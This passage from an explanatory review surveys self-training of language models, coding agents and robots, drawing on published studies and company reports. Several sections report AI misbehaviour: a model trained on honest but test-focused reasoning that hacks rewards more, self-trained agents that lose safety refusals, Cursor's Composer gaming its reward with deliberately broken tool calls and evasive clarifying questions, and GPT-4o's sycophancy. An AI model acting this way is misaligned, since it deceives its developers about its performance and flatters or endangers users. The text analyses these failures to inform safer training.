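Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model declined after 400 to 600. On 500 problems from MATH, the most common of 64 answers was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes, and 84.5% after training on true answers. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than independent errors would, so training could go wrong over a long run even if each update looks sound.

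### Gains measured against an untrained model

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as the trained versions to measure how much a model can appear to improve through sampling noise alone. They call the untrained copy's number of apparent improvements the *measured null*.

Each evaluation gave the model 128 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026. One common method counts a problem as newly solvable if the model never solved it before training and solves it at least once afterwards. By this method, 7 of 25 problems counted as newly solvable between two evaluations of the same untrained model.

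Xu and colleagues replaced it with a stricter statistical test. They pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and counted an improvement only when a trained model's success rate was higher than chance could plausibly explain. They also tested each of the untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and found no improvements.

They then trained the model for three rounds, with 256 separate math problems in each. The fine-tuned versions copied at most one answer per problem. The table gives one result for each training run. Its last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

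| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, out of 60 | Improved among the 22 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer that wins a vote of eight | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Copy own answers that match the true answer | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Policy gradient with the vote as reward | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Copy a stronger teacher's correct answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
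| None | – | 0 | 0 |

All the self-trained versions improved on some problems, but rarely on the hardest ones. The version that used true answers did little better on the hardest problems, though it was run only once, so wrong votes are unlikely to be the main reason for the small gains.

The vote was right on 70–81% of the training problems. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained the model on its votes for the AIME problems themselves, and only 26–30% of those votes were right. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 20.2%, although they had expected the poorer labels to do more damage. The model still solved every problem it had solved before, but there were only eight of these, so it had few to lose.

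One experiment tested what a model could lose in self-training, using 1,163 problems that the model answered correctly about half the time. A problem counted as solved if the model got it right in most attempts. Training on votes gained 145 problems and lost 88, while training on true answers gained 149 and lost 106. The untrained model typically appeared to lose only eight. A model can therefore lose abilities in self-training even when every label is correct.

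The policy-gradient version collapsed in all three of its runs on the AIME training set. The runs used the same problems in the same order, and 77–78% of the votes in the first round of each run were right. After that round, one model repeated itself until it hit the length limit on every attempt. Another did this on 96% of attempts after two rounds, and the third on 76% after three. The +1.6 points in the table come from the third model after it collapsed.

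Vote accuracy was an unreliable sign of collapse. In the run that collapsed after two rounds, it rose from 78% to 85% during the round that ruined the model.

Xu and colleagues don't conclude that majority-vote rewards always cause a collapse. They didn't try other learning rates, and the same method raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3% on an easier set of 175 problems without collapsing. They also didn't run a policy gradient with true answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong votes from the effect of an unstable set-up.

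All these voting experiments use problems with a short final answer. A coding agent's patches seldom match word for word, so its developers can't simply count votes. They would need another way to judge each attempt, such as having the model check its own work.

### A model that checks its own answers

A self-check can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as it approves a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a check approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. On the question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, the check would raise the share of right answers from 40% of all examples to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.24) = 57% of the approved ones. The three-sample vote lowers that share because it approves 84% of the wrong answers and only 64% of the right ones.

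*Self-Verified Distillation* tested self-checking on Qwen3 models, using mathematics, science and coding questions without answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then checked each solution in three stages:

- It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question.
- It checked the facts and logic.
- It judged whether the solution was correct.

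The model repeated every stage five times, kept only the solutions that passed every check, and then trained on those solutions.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics competition. Its average gains were 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in coding. Models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters also improved on average in all three subjects, although the smallest did slightly worse on one science test. The three-stage check gave an average gain of 8.4 points in mathematics, compared with 4.9 for a simpler check of only whether each solution was correct.

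*Self-Verified Distillation* also tested a version of unfiltered copying that removed only malformed answers. Training this way made the 4-billion-parameter model worse at coding, whereas Zhang and colleagues at Apple improved similar models without checking correctness. The sampling settings may explain the difference. *Self-Verified Distillation* used a temperature of 0.8, which favours common answers, while the Apple team used 1.6 for its two Qwen3 instruct models.

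The paper warns that the model may accept wrong solutions and reject useful ones. Training the model on its own judgements could also reinforce systematic mistakes, teach it to satisfy the checker, or make it more confident in flawed reasoning. The experiments cover only one round of training on single answers, so they don't show whether these problems would grow over repeated rounds or whether an agent could check a 50-step episode as reliably as a single answer.

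### Correct answers that teach cheating

An episode can pass a perfect check of its outcome and still teach the agent something bad. One example is an episode that succeeds by luck. Another is an episode in which the agent considers cheating but ends up with an honest solution.

A 2025 post, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested this with coding problems in which a test could be wrong. A model could cheat by writing special code to pass the faulty test instead of solving the general problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten solutions to each problem under an instruction that encouraged cheating. To keep only honest solutions, the researchers filtered them with a language model, then checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. They removed the instruction from the remaining 146 examples and fine-tuned models on them.

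The models cheated more after this training than after ordinary training on honest solutions. The reasoning in the examples may be the cause. Half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that a test was wrong. Training therefore reinforced thinking about the tests, even though the final code was honest.

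GPT-4o also cheated more after training on the same data. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less afterward, but still more than they did after ordinary training. Because the effect carried over to other models, it can't come entirely from hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini. Training on the code without the reasoning would show more directly whether the reasoning is responsible.

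When GPT-4o-mini trains on its own solutions, this method is a form of filtered self-imitation, except that the instructions change between sampling and training. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up from October 2025, found that a suitable change in the opposite direction reduces misbehaviour. The effect may therefore not appear in an agent that trains on its episodes with the original instructions in place, but it could arise if developers tell an agent to pass the tests at any cost and later delete that instruction from the training data.

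### Safety behaviour lost in self-training

A task reward can also be correct and still leave out something that matters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models became less safe as they trained themselves on ordinary tasks. They examined models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from three self-training systems. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. AgentGen creates its own planning tasks, and SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising where it recently failed.

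The Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models all gave fewer safe responses after training. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps, tested them every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The computer-use agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

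These experiments compare models before and after training, so they don't show whether self-training is worse for safety than other fine-tuning. The systems also learned from new tasks and feedback instead of copying every episode. A success filter could add to the safety problem if it counts a refusal as a failed task and discards it. Unfiltered copying would at least keep the refusals in the training data.

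Agents can become less safe without fine-tuning or any other change to their parameters. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent written strategies drawn from its earlier work, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Small safety tests can also give misleading results. Xu and colleagues first tested refusals with only ten prompts and found a ten-point drop after self-training, but the drop disappeared when they used 50 prompts. Three repetitions of the larger test gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so they conclude only that any real change in their models was smaller than about eleven points.

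## Evidence from systems in use and from robots

OpenAI, the code-editor company Cursor, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence have each described how they update models using the models' own behaviour. None reports training a model to copy all of its own episodes with equal weight, though other developers may do so without publishing it. Cursor and OpenAI use rewards, and Physical Intelligence labels good and bad behaviour. The post that introduced Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) says this is because a robot that copied its past behaviour would "keep making the same mistakes". This is consistent with the mathematical result that copying fresh episodes leaves the success rate unchanged on average.

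### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people want. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how they train the model on this data with a policy gradient. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

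0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The reward in the product is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Training a model to copy only accepted suggestions wouldn't teach it when to stay silent. If an acceptance has a weight of 1, and rejections and silence both have a weight of 0, a suggestion with a 5% chance of acceptance has an average weight of 0.05, which is higher than the weight of silence. The model would therefore learn to interrupt more often. It can learn to stay silent only if rejections have a negative weight.

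The policy gradient requires samples from the current model, so Cursor sends each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the two models differed in other ways.

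### How discarding failures taught an agent to fail

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit code. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays almost fully on-policy.

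Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. This is good evidence that the update helped, although Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may also be close to what the training rewarded.

Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formatted command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

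A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call contributes 0 because the developer discards it. On a bug that the agent fixes 10% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.8 on average. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. On a bug that the agent fixes 90% of the time, a real attempt scores +0.8 on average, so the broken call becomes less likely. The agent ends up breaking its calls only on bugs it usually fails to fix.

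The same cleaning has the opposite effect under plain copying. Every remaining example has a positive weight, so discarding the broken calls makes them rarer, just as copying only finished episodes makes an agent more likely to finish. A team that moves from copying to training with negative rewards therefore can't assume its old filters are still safe. Zhou and colleagues saw a related problem when they dropped cut-off answers from training and such answers came to dominate the model's output.

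Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. It then had to fix a subtler version of the problem. Composer was avoiding risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

### When users approve of the fault

Another danger is that the reward itself favours bad behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

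The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. The other changes affected memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

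OpenAI trained the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, which is different from self-imitation. Copying every response would have given flattery no advantage. For example, if 20% of a model's replies are flattering, and users approve of 90% of those but only 70% of the rest, copying all the replies keeps the flattering share at 20% on average. Copying only the approved replies raises it to 24% after one full refit and to about 76% after ten. A success filter built on user approval could therefore make a model more flattering, as OpenAI's reward did.

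The two companies' reports show that these faults occurred in widely used products, but give weaker evidence about the causes. Cursor could test its explanation by training two copies of Composer on the same sessions, discarding the broken calls for one and penalising them for the other. OpenAI could train the update with and without the ratings. Neither company reports such a comparison, and Cursor's A/B test measures only the effect of a whole update.

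A control group also helps only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI ran an A/B test before the release, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the positive results.

### Copying failures under a label

Physical Intelligence uses a method that keeps failed episodes without rewarding or penalising them directly. In *outcome conditioning*, the developer adds a label y to each episode, such as "success" or "failure", and trains the model by ordinary copying on all of them:

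L = −Σ log π(a | h, y)

The model has learned what failures look like, but at run time the developer always supplies the "success" label to prompt it for successful behavior.

In the example of the coding agent that has just seen a failing test, the agent investigates in 24 of the 52 successful episodes and 6 of the 48 failed ones. A model that fits this data perfectly investigates 46% of the time under the "success" label, 12.5% under the "failure" label, and 30%, the agent's existing rate, with no label. Filtered copying, which trains only on the successes, also gives 46%, so in this example the label gives no better policy than discarding the failures.

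Training on both successful and failed episodes may help because failures can still teach a robot how its arm moves or how cloth folds, and the label lets it learn this without learning to repeat the failure. However, labelling a teacher's failures in this way barely helped the student model in Lan and colleagues' study.

### Robots that make coffee and fold laundry

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, but its method, Recap, labels individual actions instead of whole episodes. A person marks each episode as a success or failure, and a second network, the *value function*, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

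The label depends on two predictions from the value function, made 50 steps, or one second, apart. Suppose it predicts 600 remaining steps now and 500 after the next 50. The robot used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so its advantage is +50. If the second prediction had been 580, the advantage would have been −30. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". For most tasks, about 40% of the robot's own data was above the threshold. When a person took over to correct the robot, the person's actions were always labeled positive.

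The training data also included human demonstrations and all the episodes from earlier rounds, good and bad. Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, which they found helped avoid drift. They left out the quality label in 30% of the training examples, so the same network also learned to copy the whole mixture without it. They don't report how well the robot performed in that mode.

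Amin and colleagues tested the robots on making a double espresso, assembling cardboard boxes in a factory, and folding both simple and varied laundry. Compared with the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the final model more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which they scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

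Human corrections contributed to some of these gains, so the clearest evidence on learning from the robot's own episodes comes from folding T-shirts and shorts. The robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successful runs per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. In box assembly, which did use corrections, successful runs per hour fell after the first round and then doubled after the second.

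Amin and colleagues also used Recap to stop a robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They credit reinforcement learning alone, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with human corrections for this task, so the corrections may have helped.

On the simple laundry task, Recap completed far more successful runs per hour than PPO or *advantage-weighted regression*, a form of copying that gives better actions more weight. All three methods used the same robot data. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but made the robot slow, and PPO stayed stable only when it changed the policy very little. However, the other two methods started from a pretrained model that had never seen the advantage labels, so the difference may not come entirely from how the methods used the robot's episodes.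 The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the same episodes without labels.

### A lucky result gets the good label

Outcome conditioning has a known weakness, which is that the label describes what happened, not whether the decision was sound. Suppose a robot can grasp a shirt carefully and always finish in 60 seconds, or grasp it hastily and finish in 40 seconds a quarter of the time and 120 seconds otherwise. The hasty grasp takes 100 seconds on average. If the developer labels each run with its duration and then asks for 40 seconds, the robot will choose the hasty grasp every time, however much data it was trained on, because every 40-second run began with a hasty grasp.

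The problem is milder with a plain success label. The coding agent learns from some lucky submissions, as it does under filtered copying, but it still improves.

Recap's value function reduces the effect of luck on the labels. It predicts the average outcome from each situation, and an action's label uses the prediction one second later. An accident ten seconds after a good grasp therefore doesn't change the grasp's label, but a lucky slip of the cloth within that second still does. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues used the result of the rest of the episode instead of that prediction, so later accidents could also affect the label. They note that this estimate is noisier.

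Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7*, relies on duration labels of this kind. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on human demonstrations and on episodes from earlier models, including failures. The labels could include the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. At run time, they ask for top quality, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recorded episodes. Asking for top quality and no mistakes should exclude many hasty runs, but a hasty run that happened to go well could still have all three requested labels.

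The same work includes the robot experiment closest to copying everything. Ai and colleagues trained a version without the labels, and it did worse than the full model on all the tasks from the π∗0.6 paper, especially in successful runs per hour. They argue that a model trained on mixed data without labels blends good and bad ways of doing a task. A version trained with labels but without the episodes from earlier models also did worse.

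Both the labels and the episodes therefore mattered. But the data came from people and several earlier models, some of them specialists that reinforcement learning had already improved, so this wasn't self-imitation. These two comparisons also don't show whether the unlabelled episodes did harm. Testing that would require comparing the version without labels with one that also left out the earlier models' episodes.

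### Copying successes when success is rare

Filtered copying gained much less than a value-based method in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers started with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that failed completely on their simulated tasks. They fine-tuned it on one human demonstration per task and then let it practise.

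For filtered copying, the robot made 20 attempts in each of 20 rounds. After every round, Kowshik and colleagues trained it on the demonstration and all the successes so far. Their own method, MIDAS, freezes the model and trains a small second network to adjust its movements, using a value estimate learned from both successes and failures.

| Training | LIBERO-Long, 10 tasks | RoboCasa, 3 tasks |
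|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Demonstration, then filtered copying | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Demonstration, then MIDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

Filtered copying doubled the success rate on one LIBERO task, from 34% to 68%, but lowered it on two others. On placing a book in a holder, it fell from 37.3% to 28.0%. On the other task, the success rate started at only 4%, so a round of 20 attempts had a 44% chance of containing no successes, and the robot had little to copy.

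Another possible explanation is that exact filtering can only choose among actions the policy already takes, and the right movement may not be among them. At one critical moment in a task, Kowshik and colleagues found that the filtered policy's movements stayed close to the original model's and failed, while MIDAS chose a very different movement and succeeded. This is a single example, but it fits their other finding that continuing to push MIDAS towards its past successes lowered its performance on the one task where they tried it.

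The size of the gap is less certain, because Kowshik and colleagues don't show that the two methods had the same amount of practice. Filtered copying used 400 attempts, while MIDAS collected the equivalent of about 200 full-length attempts on LIBERO in its warm-up alone. They stopped filtered copying after 20 rounds because its success rate had levelled off, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. They tested filtered copying only in simulation, but they also tested MIDAS on a real two-armed robot. About six hours of practice on that robot raised MIDAS's success rate at placing a knife and a donut on a plate from 27% to 80%.
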